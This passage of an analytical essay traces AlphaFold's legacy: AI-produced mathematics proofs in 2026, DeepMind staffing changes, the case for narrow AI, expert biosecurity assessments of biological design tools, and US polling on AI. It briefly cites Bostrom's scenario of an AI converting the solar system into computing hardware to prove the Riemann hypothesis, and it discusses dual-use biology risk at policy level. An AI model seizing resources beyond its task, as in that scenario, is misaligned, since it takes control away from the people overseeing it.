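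According to OpenAI (2026), the proof came from a general-purpose reasoning model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics or aimed at this problem in particular. The company was testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems when it produced the proof, which outside mathematicians then checked.

Unlike DeepMind in 2020, OpenAI also raised AI risk in the announcement itself. It wrote that AI was about to take a serious role in creative research, above all in AI research, and that this added to its sense of urgency about "the challenges of aligning very intelligent systems", meaning the difficulty of making them do what people want. A company can evidently celebrate a scientific result and mention danger in the same text. But OpenAI was writing in 2026 about a general-purpose model, and its readers had heard about AI risk for years.

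The objection about suitable problems soon came up again in mathematics. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) asked what sets these problems apart. Erdős posed thousands of questions, including one that was both deep and simple to explain. If AI could solve only problems like his, its success would reveal little about the rest of mathematics, just as AlphaFold's success might reveal little about the rest of biology.

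Later results covered a much wider range of problems. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted OpenAI's statement that an internal version of Astra, its next major model, had produced new results on ten mathematics problems. Finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 in total at the prices OpenAI charged for an existing model. In September, OpenAI solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

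On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of papers. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, spread across most broad areas of mathematics. The model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and proved special cases of another 27 per cent. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures. For 42 per cent, OpenAI supplied a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results each came from one prompt to one AI agent.

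These numbers help with the problem of selection, because they include the failures. About 234 of the 4,000 problems got a full solution:

0.63 × 372 ≈ 234, and 234 / 4,000 ≈ 6%

In 2020, nobody outside DeepMind could tell how many other problems the methods that worked on proteins would have failed to solve. In 2026, we know that the model did not solve most of the problems on its list, but its 234 solutions in many branches of mathematics are too many to explain by one lucky choice of problem.

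The mathematicians were as surprised as the biologists had been. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the results was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer wrote "I am stunned" after recognising a favourite technique of his, which the model had used on two problems he considered as far apart as possible.

Then, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Alpöge found the proof by working with the company's Claude models. It was about 17 million lines of Lean, and a group of independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs.

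Kai Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, collected some of the forecasts that failed. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments, had given a 10 per cent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems by the end of the year. The Riemann Hypothesis is one of these seven famous problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, writes that a dinner companion asked him the evening before the announcement whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

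The Riemann forecasts are stronger evidence for the warning about AI than AlphaFold was. In 2020 the biologists had seen only one earlier success in their field, but some of the Riemann forecasters had already watched AI solve a series of hard problems and still set their dates too late. However, Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it months earlier with other mathematicians, who were still checking it in late November. If the proof is correct, people could prove the hypothesis without AI, and some of the surprise was about how hard the problem was rather than about what AI could do.

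General-purpose models seem to have produced these results, although the evidence is uneven. OpenAI said so explicitly about the unit distance problem. Astra was the company's next major model, not a specialised mathematics program. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) attributes the Riemann proof to Alpöge's work with "internal Claude models", and Claude is a general-purpose system. For the October results, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* mentions only an "internal frontier model", which is less explicit.

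The objection to the warning is now much weaker in one respect. AlphaFold 2 learned from a large archive of solved examples of the same problem. An unsolved mathematical conjecture has no such archive, and the models worked on many different conjectures without a new system for each. But mathematics still has a clear test of success, because people and computers can check a proof. OpenAI itself called mathematics a "particularly clear testbed" for reasoning. The results therefore support the warning for problems with checkable answers, including some very different from protein prediction, but they are weaker evidence about other problems. Kai Williams suggests that AI models might solve the hardest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

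In medicine, by contrast, a clinical trial can take years to show whether an idea was right, so neither researchers nor their programs can learn from thousands of quick attempts. The headlines of 2020 overstated how much medical progress to expect.

Some writers treated the Riemann proof as a possible warning about AI, a reception AlphaFold did not get. Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and Kai Williams used the phrase as a question in his subtitle. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already imagined, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis and turns the solar system into computing hardware to do it. Protein folding had no such story, and it raised hopes of new medicines. The Riemann proof had no obvious benefit for patients, came from a general-purpose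 model, and appeared in 2026, when readers already knew about AI risk. Any of these differences could have made alarm more likely, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

DeepMind's staff moves are another way to judge what AlphaFold foretold. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* summarises a July 2026 Financial Times report that the company had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors to other work over the previous year, and that nearly a quarter of its full-time authors had left. Many of those who stayed were building on Gemini, Google's general-purpose model. Others worked on enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, or moved to the drug company Isomorphic Labs.

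John Jumper moved furthest from protein research. Google had put him on a team meant to help its programming AI catch up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but in June he announced he was leaving for Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic*). Two colleagues from the AlphaFold team, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, were to follow him.

In August, Google announced that Demis Hassabis would step down as DeepMind's chief executive and become chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quoted a statement that the priority was to deliver the Gemini plan "as we progress toward AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

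This does not mean that AlphaFold had failed or that DeepMind had lost interest in science. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group's methods helped lead to AlphaFold, told Scientific American that she would have done the same. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" she asked. Commercial pressure also contributed, since DeepMind was competing with OpenAI and Anthropic to build AI agents. A company can move staff for these reasons whether AI is advancing quickly or slowly, so the break-up is weak evidence of rapid progress.

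The mathematical results of 2026 came from general-purpose models, and DeepMind itself now builds tools for scientists on top of one. Someone who took AlphaFold as the pattern for future progress in 2020 would probably have expected a series of specialised systems instead, each with its own data and grand challenge. DeepMind expected much the same and organised its research that way for nine years.

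These models belong to the same broad family as GPT-3, which in 2020 looked much less impressive than AlphaFold at hard science. djbinder recalls that people were still mocking such models a few years ago because they could not reliably multiply numbers. On LessWrong, adamShimi had identified GPT-3 as the more direct danger, and that judgment now looks right. Anyone trying to foresee which technology would soon worry people would have done better to study language models than protein prediction.

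That makes AlphaFold a weaker guide to which systems to watch, but it does less to weaken its lesson about expert forecasts. Someone who concluded only that specialists can be years too slow to predict what learning systems will do would have been better prepared for 2026 than someone who dismissed AlphaFold as a special case. But the same person might also have wrongly expected many new medicines.

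### AlphaFold as the kind of AI to build

Some of the people most worried about general AI treat AlphaFold as a model for what to build instead. The Future of Life Institute did so in its statement on the 2024 Nobel Prizes. Anthony Aguirre, who wrote that statement, argues more broadly in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* that people should build powerful tools that stay under human control, and should not build AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent all at once.

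AlphaFold fits this programme. It surpasses people at one difficult task, but it pursues no aims of its own and does nothing until a scientist gives it a sequence. When campaigners are asked whether stopping work on general AI would mean giving up cures and discoveries, they can answer that one of the most celebrated scientific achievements of modern AI came from a system that cannot hold a conversation. In 2020 adamShimi held a milder view, that if advances in AI were unavoidable, it was better to have more like AlphaFold.

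The main reply in the same thread came from James_Miller, who argued that a narrow success can still bring general AI closer by attracting money and talent. The careers of Jumper, Adler and Pritzel fit his prediction closely, since all three helped build the best-known narrow system in science and then went to work on general-purpose AI, first at Google or directly at one of its rivals. According to Constantin, Jumper said that Hassabis had taken a real chance on him by letting him lead the AlphaFold team six months after his doctorate. AlphaFold gave him years of experience running an ambitious AI project, which will now benefit Anthropic.

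Still, three careers are not enough to show that AlphaFold sped up general AI. The leading companies were competing hard for researchers and might have hired these three whatever they had worked on before. DeepMind's founders had set out to create general AI long before AlphaFold. AlphaFold 2 also relied on ideas from elsewhere in AI, such as attention, which came from machine translation. James_Miller's point about money is harder to check, because nobody has measured how much of the later investment in AI was due to AlphaFold's prestige.

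Campaigners can accept most of this and still defend their position, because they want rules against general systems. If those rules held, a researcher who left a narrow project would have no general one to join, and James_Miller's objection would be much weaker.

The mathematical results are a more serious problem for the case for narrow AI. In 2020 a supporter of narrow AI could point out that the specialised system had solved a major scientific problem while the general one wrote amusing text. By the end of 2026 general-purpose models had solved hundreds of open problems without a separate project for each, so a society that gave up such models would lose more than it would have in 2020. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how dangerous general systems are, and AlphaFold's record provides no evidence about that.

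The campaigners' example also depends on AlphaFold being safe. A narrow domain cannot guarantee safety, because a program that only designed toxins would also be narrow.

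## Whether there was a biological risk to report: the expert assessments

If AlphaFold added little to anyone's ability to cause harm, reporters who left misuse out of their stories were accurate, and the omission needs no special explanation. Since 2023, biosecurity specialists have published several assessments of AI tools for biology. Most discuss AlphaFold only briefly, but they show how specialists compare predicting a protein's shape with other things AI can do.

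### Advice, design and prediction

In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink, a biosecurity researcher at Oxford, distinguished chatbots from biological design tools, which helps to classify AlphaFold. A chatbot can explain published science to a beginner, help with planning and suggest why an experiment went wrong, so it mainly gives more people access to abilities that specialists already have. Sandbrink expected design tools, which propose new molecules, mainly to help groups that already have skilled staff, by expanding what those groups could make and increasing the worst harm they could do.

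Sandbrink worried most about people using chatbots and design tools together. Chatbots alone could let more people do what experts can do now, and design tools alone could let a few experts do more than before. Together, they might give many people abilities beyond those experts have now. He called these risks "still largely speculative" and wanted researchers to measure them, above all by comparing people who use AI with people who have only the internet.

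AlphaFold 2 belongs to neither of his groups, since it gives no advice and proposes no molecules. It predicts a protein's shape, which may help a scientist understand how the protein works, whether the aim is to block it or exploit it. The scientist must already have the sequence and know what to look for, and must still do the laboratory work afterwards.

Other specialists have disagreed about whether structure predictors count as design tools. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, treats the two separately. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, published by GovAI, gives AlphaFold 2 as an example of a tool that performs one specific task, and describes design tools as perhaps the most notable kind. But Moulange, Langenkamp and colleagues, in *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023), counted structure predictors as design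 tools and saw "new and significant dual-use risks" in the whole group. "Dual-use" means useful for both good and harmful purposes. They argued that accurate predictions help people working on biological agents, whether vaccines or pathogens.

The disagreement is partly about whether the term "design tools" includes AlphaFold. If a text includes it and describes design tools as dangerous, readers may think AlphaFold has dangerous capabilities that it lacks.

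Structure prediction also has a protective use. Many companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous. Sandbrink recommended that future checks predict the shapes of the proteins a customer's DNA would produce and compare them with the shapes of known harmful proteins.

### DeepMind's verdict on AlphaFold 3

DeepMind published its own assessment on the day it announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. Griffin and colleagues, who included John Jumper, concluded that the company could release the system safely. They found no "material uplift" in risk compared with other leading structure predictors that anyone could already use.

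They described how the company had reached this view. Staff and outside experts listed possible benefits and harms and estimated how likely and how serious each one was, and an internal council reviewed the list. The company also compared AlphaFold 3 with the Protein Data Bank, which already contains measured structures from viruses and other pathogens. Over the whole of AlphaFold's development, it had consulted more than 50 experts, in fields from virology to national security. They probably include the 30 or so whom DeepMind consulted about AlphaFold 2.

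The company was judging its own product, which it had good reasons to release. Griffin and colleagues did not name the experts or say whether any of them disagreed, and they reported no experiment that measured how much the system would help someone with bad intentions. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust.

The choice of baseline also matters. Suppose that five tools appear one after another, and that each adds a tenth to what its users could do with the previous one. Each developer could truthfully report a small increase over what was already available. But the fifth tool would leave users about 61 per cent more capable than they were before the first:

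1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61

These numbers are invented, but the problem applies to AlphaFold because some of its competitors were based on it. OpenFold, for instance, is an open copy of AlphaFold 2. A comparison with such tools leaves out whatever AlphaFold 2 had already added.

The company's baseline, the tools already available, was reasonable for deciding whether to release AlphaFold 3, because withholding a tool does little good if a malicious user can download one that is nearly as useful. Judging the whole AlphaFold line would require comparing the present with the world before 2020. DeepMind's 2022 account of the first release came closer to doing this when it described the many practical barriers to causing harm with proteins.

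Google claimed that AlphaFold 3 was much better than existing methods at predicting interactions, and DeepMind found no material uplift. Both can be true if a shortage of predicted structures was never the main obstacle to making biological weapons.

Griffin and colleagues emphasised benefits even in a document about risk. They discussed research on cholera, tuberculosis and malaria before misuse, and wrote that other publications had paid too little attention to what AI could do for biosecurity. They also announced a small trial of screening users' requests on the AlphaFold website, to prepare for future models that might be more dangerous.

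### Three assessments from outside the company

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, appointed a committee to study the wider question in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The committee reviewed published research and heard from scientists about threats that could cause an epidemic or a pandemic. It considered three tasks: designing a single molecule, modifying an existing pathogen and designing a new virus.

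The committee found that AI tools could already design simple molecules, including toxins, but could not design a new virus from scratch, the capability that worried the committee most. One reason was a lack of data. AlphaFold learned from protein structures that laboratories had measured over decades and recorded in a standard form. No comparable archive links the genetic sequences of viruses to how easily they spread or how ill they make people.

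A person with a design would still have to make and test it, and the committee judged that better AI models for biology do not remove this bottleneck. It described AlphaFold as an accurate predictive model. Its concern about the misuse of protein tools was that someone might use them to redesign molecules.

The committee based its conclusions more on expert judgement than on experiments. Its members noted a "distinct lack of empirical data" on the risks of AI tools for biology and did not present their report as a formal risk assessment.

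The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), an American organisation for researchers who engineer living things, published a white paper that September. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025) drew on the literature and on informal interviews with ten experts. Rivera counted AlphaFold as a design tool in the broad sense, but thought that the ability to design new proteins could be more hazardous than structure prediction.

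Rivera used AlphaFold 3 to show how a safety rule can miss its target. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report to the government on any model trained mainly on biological data with more than 10²³ computing operations. AlphaFold 3 took about 1.38 × 10²³ operations to train. RFdiffusion, a protein design tool from David Baker's laboratory, took about 2.14 × 10²⁰:

(1.38 × 10²³) / (2.14 × 10²⁰) ≈ 645

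AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, needed about 645 times as much computing as RFdiffusion, which designs proteins. That put AlphaFold 3 above the executive order's threshold, while RFdiffusion fell far below it. The Trump administration has since rescinded the order, but the example shows that the amount of computing a model needs is a poor guide to its danger.

The third assessment rated individual tools. RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think-tank, examined more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries. They chose 57 that represented the most advanced abilities and scored each on what someone could misuse it to do, how mature it was and how easy it was to obtain. According to RAND, the researchers rated 13 of the 57 "red", a high priority for safeguards, and 15 "amber", which called for case-by-case review. The other 29 needed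 no immediate action.

The index does not show where AlphaFold ranks. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria 2026) lists the index's eight categories, which include protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties but no separate category for structure prediction. *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues 2026), a project from a 2026 hackathon, notes that the index does not name the 57 tools, probably to avoid guiding people who want to misuse them. It also reports that protein engineering had the most tools needing immediate action. When the research group Epoch AI adapted these categories for its own survey, it put both protein design and structure prediction under protein engineering. A high count for protein engineering is therefore not evidence that structure predictors are dangerous.

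RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* does show that prediction can be risky. It explains that some red tools can predict which mutations might help a pandemic pathogen escape people's immunity. Such a tool is much closer to a harmful use than one that predicts the shape of a protein. The risk depends more on what a tool predicts than on whether specialists call it a predictor or a designer.

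The National Academies' committee and Rivera both linked the greater hazard to design, and none of the three assessments singled out AlphaFold as a danger. Their agreement is more persuasive than DeepMind's verdict alone because the people involved had different interests. Rivera wrote for an organisation of researchers, who might be expected to favour light rules. Richard Moulange, who had warned about the whole group of tools in 2023, helped produce the index.

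All three appeared more than four years after AlphaFold 2's success, so no reporter could have consulted them in November 2020. The most relevant expert opinion then was the advice DeepMind had received but not yet published. Journalists who ignored misuse came to much the same conclusion as later specialists, but nothing in their articles suggests they had asked anyone about the risk.

### AlphaFold's influence on design tools

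The strongest argument for concern is that AlphaFold helped other people build tools more dangerous than AlphaFold. DeepMind accepts part of this argument. Griffin and colleagues wrote that AlphaFold and design models have a "shared intellectual lineage" and that the breakthrough had supported progress in protein design.

Protein designers can check their proposals with AlphaFold 2, so they have fewer to make and test, and some scientists adapted its open code for design work. RFdiffusion combines the method behind image generators with RoseTTAFold, a structure predictor that Baker's laboratory developed in 2021 using ideas from AlphaFold 2. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025-2026*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological threats, credits AlphaFold's successive versions and DeepMind's AlphaProteo with advancing both prediction and design.

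AlphaProteo designs proteins that attach to a chosen target. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that AlphaProteo's designs bound to seven targets between three and 300 times more strongly than those made by earlier methods. DeepMind made AlphaFold's predicted structures free to everyone, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) it lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo. The company may have commercial reasons for this restriction, which makes the design tool much harder to obtain than the predictions.

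One count suggests that AlphaFold's direct influence is modest. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. Developers made 253 of these by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further for a new task. Only seven of the 253 started from AlphaFold 2, compared with 58 from ESM-2, a model trained on protein sequences. But the count leaves out designers who use AlphaFold to check their work and developers who borrowed its ideas, and these kinds of influence are probably more important.

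It is also hard to know what would have happened without AlphaFold. Baker had designed new proteins long before it, in work that won him his share of the Nobel Prize, and other groups might have reached AlphaFold 2's accuracy within a few years. Today's design tools would therefore probably have been developed without AlphaFold, but some years later.

### The scientists' case for open tools

Many of the people who build design tools think that restricting them would do more harm than good. Rivera describes voluntary commitments on the responsible use of AI in protein design, which members of the field launched in March 2024 and 186 people had signed by April 2025. Scientists from Rosetta Commons, a consortium that develops protein design software, also contributed to a US government consultation on the subject with their *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*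 (2024).

At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a digital design becomes a hazard only when somebody makes the molecule, and that finding a molecule that works usually takes extensive laboratory testing. On this view, governments should concentrate on the step from design to molecule, for example by making DNA suppliers check their orders and customers.

Openness also has practical benefits. Researchers who can run a model only through a website cannot retrain it for their own problems or build it into other software, and may be unable to check its makers' claims. Scientists raised these objections when DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code. Rivera adds that universities, which build many of the tools, can rarely afford to run a controlled service. Academic developers are also poorly placed to decide which users to trust, and their decisions could shut out scientists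 at less well-known institutions.

Sandbrink and Rivera both described the main drawback of openness, which is that once developers publish a model's weights, other people can copy it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can monitor what they do with it. Rivera also doubted that the need for extensive testing would protect people for long, because better tools would produce designs that were more likely to work the first time. He thought detecting a threat at the design stage would be more effective than waiting until someone had made it.

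Even so, he concluded that controlled access was not the right measure for most current design tools. Specialists had not agreed on which abilities were dangerous, so developers did not know what to guard against. If that was true of design tools in 2025, the case for restricting access to a structure predictor was even weaker.

The record of open release is less reassuring for the most capable tools. Eight of the 13 tools that the index rated red were fully open source. According to Chan and colleagues, the index showed no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it.

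### The position in 2026

The experts interviewed for NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026) saw continued refinement of biological tools in early 2026 rather than a sudden jump. A new version of RFdiffusion was about ten times faster than the last and free to download, and many scientists were using Boltz-2, an open structure predictor. AlphaFold thus had competitors in structure prediction, which further reduces what it adds for a malicious user.

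One of the National Academies' conclusions now needs an update. Researchers have used AI to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria rather than people, and 16 of these worked in the laboratory. The new viruses resembled a known one. Chan and colleagues found no published study that used AI to design a new human pathogen and showed in experiments that it worked. They treat predicting a structure, designing a working protein and producing a living organism as separate achievements, and progress in producing organisms does not make structure prediction more dangerous.

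Specialists are now paying more attention to AI agents, which are general-purpose models that can carry out a series of tasks and operate other software. In the RAND study *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found that agents could take the first steps in using biological tools, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. Chan and colleagues also mention that Anthropic's Claude designed new proteins by itself and that laboratory tests confirmed they worked. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, considered agents' use of biological tools in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026).

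These developments blur Sandbrink's distinction, as he had expected. They also affect the assessment of AlphaFold, because a predictor that mainly helps trained biologists may help people without that training once an agent can choose it, run it and explain the results. Most of the danger would come from the agent, but DeepMind could not have fully assessed that danger by looking at AlphaFold alone.

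Experiments on how much general-purpose models help beginners have given mixed results. In a randomised trial with 153 people, access to mid-2025 AI models did not significantly improve success at laboratory tasks. In another study, beginners with AI help were about four times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as those with only the internet. This fits the committee's view that laboratory work is the harder barrier. However, the models have improved since then. In April 2026, according to NTI, both Anthropic and OpenAI judged that their newest models could meaningfully help users with some technical background, but could not match an expert's help with a new weapon capable of catastrophe. DeepMind's assessment of AlphaFold 3 had been much milder.

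Few developers of specialised tools publish any risk assessment. Epoch AI found documented assessments for 2.5 per cent of the 1,196 models it reviewed, or about 30. General-purpose models from the leading companies made up 60 per cent of those, leaving about a dozen others. DeepMind's assessment of AlphaFold's risks had gaps, but few builders of biological tools had published as much.

Governments and researchers have also proposed controls outside the models. In February 2026 a Republican and a Democratic US senator introduced a bill that would require DNA suppliers to screen orders and verify customers. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) covered nine measures that RAND proposed in August, including protecting some of the biological tools and datasets that also contribute to medical advances. By then, reporters who wanted to write about AI and biological danger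 had plenty of specialists to call and documents to read, unlike in 2020.

### Researchers who published their own warning

Specialists can receive a scientific AI system differently when its users write about misuse, as a 2022 paper shows. "Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery", by Urbina and three colleagues, reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that an AI model for discovering medicines could also propose toxic chemicals. Because the danger is in the title, any accurate description of the paper has to mention it.

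Specialists have cited it as a warning ever since. It is the first example in Sandbrink's introduction. The National Academies' committee mentioned it in the opening paragraph of its chapter on design and risk, and Chan and colleagues still used it as an example in 2026. The last two texts also discuss AlphaFold, but as an example of accurate prediction.

The way Urbina and colleagues framed their paper probably explains part of this contrast. If they had described only the medicines their model might find, later writers would have had much less reason to remember the paper as a warning. But the paper also demonstrated that the model could suggest harmful molecules. DeepMind had no such demonstration and could not have run the same test, because AlphaFold 2 does not suggest molecules.

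This demonstration went only as far as proposing chemicals, which someone would still have to make before they could be used as weapons. The National Academies' committee also cautioned that designing a biological agent that spreads from person to person is harder than designing a toxic molecule.

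## Public opinion: surveys since 2021 and experiments on benefit messages

Most people learn about AI from the news and the tools they use, and few read biosecurity assessments. If the hopeful presentation of AlphaFold made the public less worried, surveys might show it, and experimenters should be able to produce a similar effect by giving people a short text about a technology's benefits. Pollsters have often asked Americans about AI since 2021, and psychologists have tested messages about benefits for more than two decades. Hardly any of this work mentions AlphaFold, so it provides only indirect evidence about AlphaFold's effect.

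### Who has heard of AlphaFold

No published poll seems to have asked people whether they have heard of AlphaFold. By June 2025, 95 per cent of American adults had heard at least a little about AI, according to jc-aiwiki's notes on a Pew Research Center survey, but people can know about AI without knowing what it has done in biology.

Other surveys suggest that science news reaches fewer people than scientists might hope. Research!America's *Can you name a living scientist?* reports on a question the organisation has asked Americans for about a decade, and concludes from the answers that scientists have little visibility. In University of Aberdeen's *It isn't what you know, it's what you think you know*, the Oxford biochemist Alison Woollard describes a survey she helped lead after many months of public talk about PCR tests, in which 30 per cent of people had not heard of PCR or did not know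 that it could detect the coronavirus. AlphaFold never had that much exposure, so a large part of the public has probably never heard of it.

News about AlphaFold cannot have reassured people who never heard it. But some people may have picked up the general idea that AI helps find medicines and forgotten the name AlphaFold, so even a poll about AlphaFold could miss part of its influence.

### Concern about AI since 2021

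The most useful record of American opinion comes from Pew Research Center, a non-partisan organisation that recruits a survey panel from random addresses. In six surveys, it has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the results of all six.

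| Survey dates | More concerned | More excited | Both equally | AI news since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% | (series begins) |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% | AlphaFold Database expands, ChatGPT launches |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% | ChatGPT spreads |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% | AlphaFold 3 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% | Nobel Prizes for AI work |
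| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 9% | 37% | AI disproves Erdős's unit distance conjecture |

Concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the following summer, during ChatGPT's first eight months. OpenAI had launched the chatbot less than two weeks before the December interviews began.

The other changes in concern are too small to interpret. The 2026 survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points. If two surveys each have that margin, the difference between them has a margin of about 2.5 points:

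√(1.8² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.5

Neither the one-point rise in concern between 2021 and 2022 nor any change since the summer of 2023 is that large. The 2021–2022 rise is also less certain because Pew changed the question's wording. In 2021 the question began by describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do, such as recognising speech or pictures.

AlphaFold's Nobel Prize came between the surveys of August 2024 and June 2025. Over that period, concern about AI fell from 51 to 50 per cent, and excitement fell from 11 to 10 per cent. If celebrating AlphaFold had made Americans much warmer towards AI in general, these figures should have changed more. The prize could still have had a small effect. Hinton's warnings in the week of the prize may have pushed opinion the other way.

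The series began a year after CASP14, so it cannot show whether the original news changed anyone's mind. Other polls do not clearly show this either. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* reviewed surveys from the United States and Britain and found mixed evidence on whether people feel more positive or negative about AI and on how their feelings are changing. Sentiment in the United States has recently been negative. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that an index of sentiment about AI stood at 42 out of 100 in October 2026, based on more than 7,300 adults.

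In Pew's 2026 survey, 71 per cent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that people also fear that AI will weaken basic human abilities and that nobody can really control it. A program that predicts a protein's shape gives people little reason to think of these dangers.

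### Hopes for medicine and discovery

Curing disease, the promise most often attached to AlphaFold, is also Americans' most common hope for AI. In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans for Anthropic. When respondents chose their three biggest hopes for AI, 48 per cent picked curing diseases such as cancer and Alzheimer's, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*. Helping people with disabilities came second, at 36 per cent. The most common fear was job loss, at 64 per cent.

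DeepMind's talk of treatments therefore suited its audience. People wanted cures for cancer long before AlphaFold, so this does not show that DeepMind created the hope. Any company that wants good publicity would emphasise what people already want, and a single survey cannot show how much the message affected opinion beyond that existing wish.

People are less enthusiastic about AI when they imagine being the patient. The June 2026 survey that found 52 per cent more concerned than excited about AI also included questions on healthcare, which Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, analysed. Sixty per cent said they would be uncomfortable with AI in their own care for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as would be comfortable. On whether such uses would improve patients' health, the public was evenly divided:

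- 37 per cent expected better health.
- 36 per cent expected worse health.
- 26 per cent expected little difference.

Even these divided views are more favorable than opinion on AI in general. The same respondents were almost six times as likely to be mainly concerned about AI as mainly excited (52% against 9%). The comparison is loose, since one question is about feelings and the other about results. But the overall division on patients' health had also barely changed since 2022, while general concern about AI had risen by 14 points. Many people evidently judge medical AI separately from other AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) likewise notes, citing earlier surveys, that citizens tend to be optimistic about some medical uses.

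Young adults are an exception, so a hopeful medical story does not protect AI's reputation with everyone. Among adults under 30, the share expecting AI to worsen patients' health rose from 29 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* reports that their general worry about AI has also risen.

These healthcare questions are about doctors and patients, whereas AlphaFold is a laboratory tool. A wrong diagnosis can hurt the person answering the survey, while a wrong protein prediction usually wastes a scientist's time, and any drug that came from it would still have to pass clinical trials. People may therefore feel better about AI that helps develop medicines than about AI used in their own care, which would explain why many hope for cures but few want AI involved in their diagnosis.

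In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), 39 per cent of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 91 per cent of staff at the AI company Anthropic. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (박정환, 2026), a summary for Korean programmers, the survey company Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel in August 2026, and Anthropic polled 1,334 employees. Half the adults answered about 2027 and half about 2030. They judged whether AI would be able to do eight tasks as well as a skilled professional, from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery.

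The 39 per cent leaves out people who answered "don't know", who made up between 12 and 21 per cent of the public sample, depending on the question. Counting them would lower the figure to roughly a third:

0.39 × 0.88 ≈ 0.34, and 0.39 × 0.79 ≈ 0.31

When Morning Consult repeated the survey in late September with 7,613 adults, the figure before this adjustment was 44 per cent.

Two of AlphaFold's makers won a Nobel Prize less than two years before the August survey, in which 39 per cent of respondents expected AI to make a great discovery by 2030. That share should have been higher if most people had taken the prize as proof that AI can make such discoveries. A respondent who knew all about AlphaFold could still reasonably say no, crediting the discovery to the scientists and regarding AlphaFold as their instrument, since Hassabis himself had said that AI could not yet come up with the right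 question. The survey suggests that the public did not widely see AlphaFold as evidence of AI progress, but it does not show how many people had considered AlphaFold at all.

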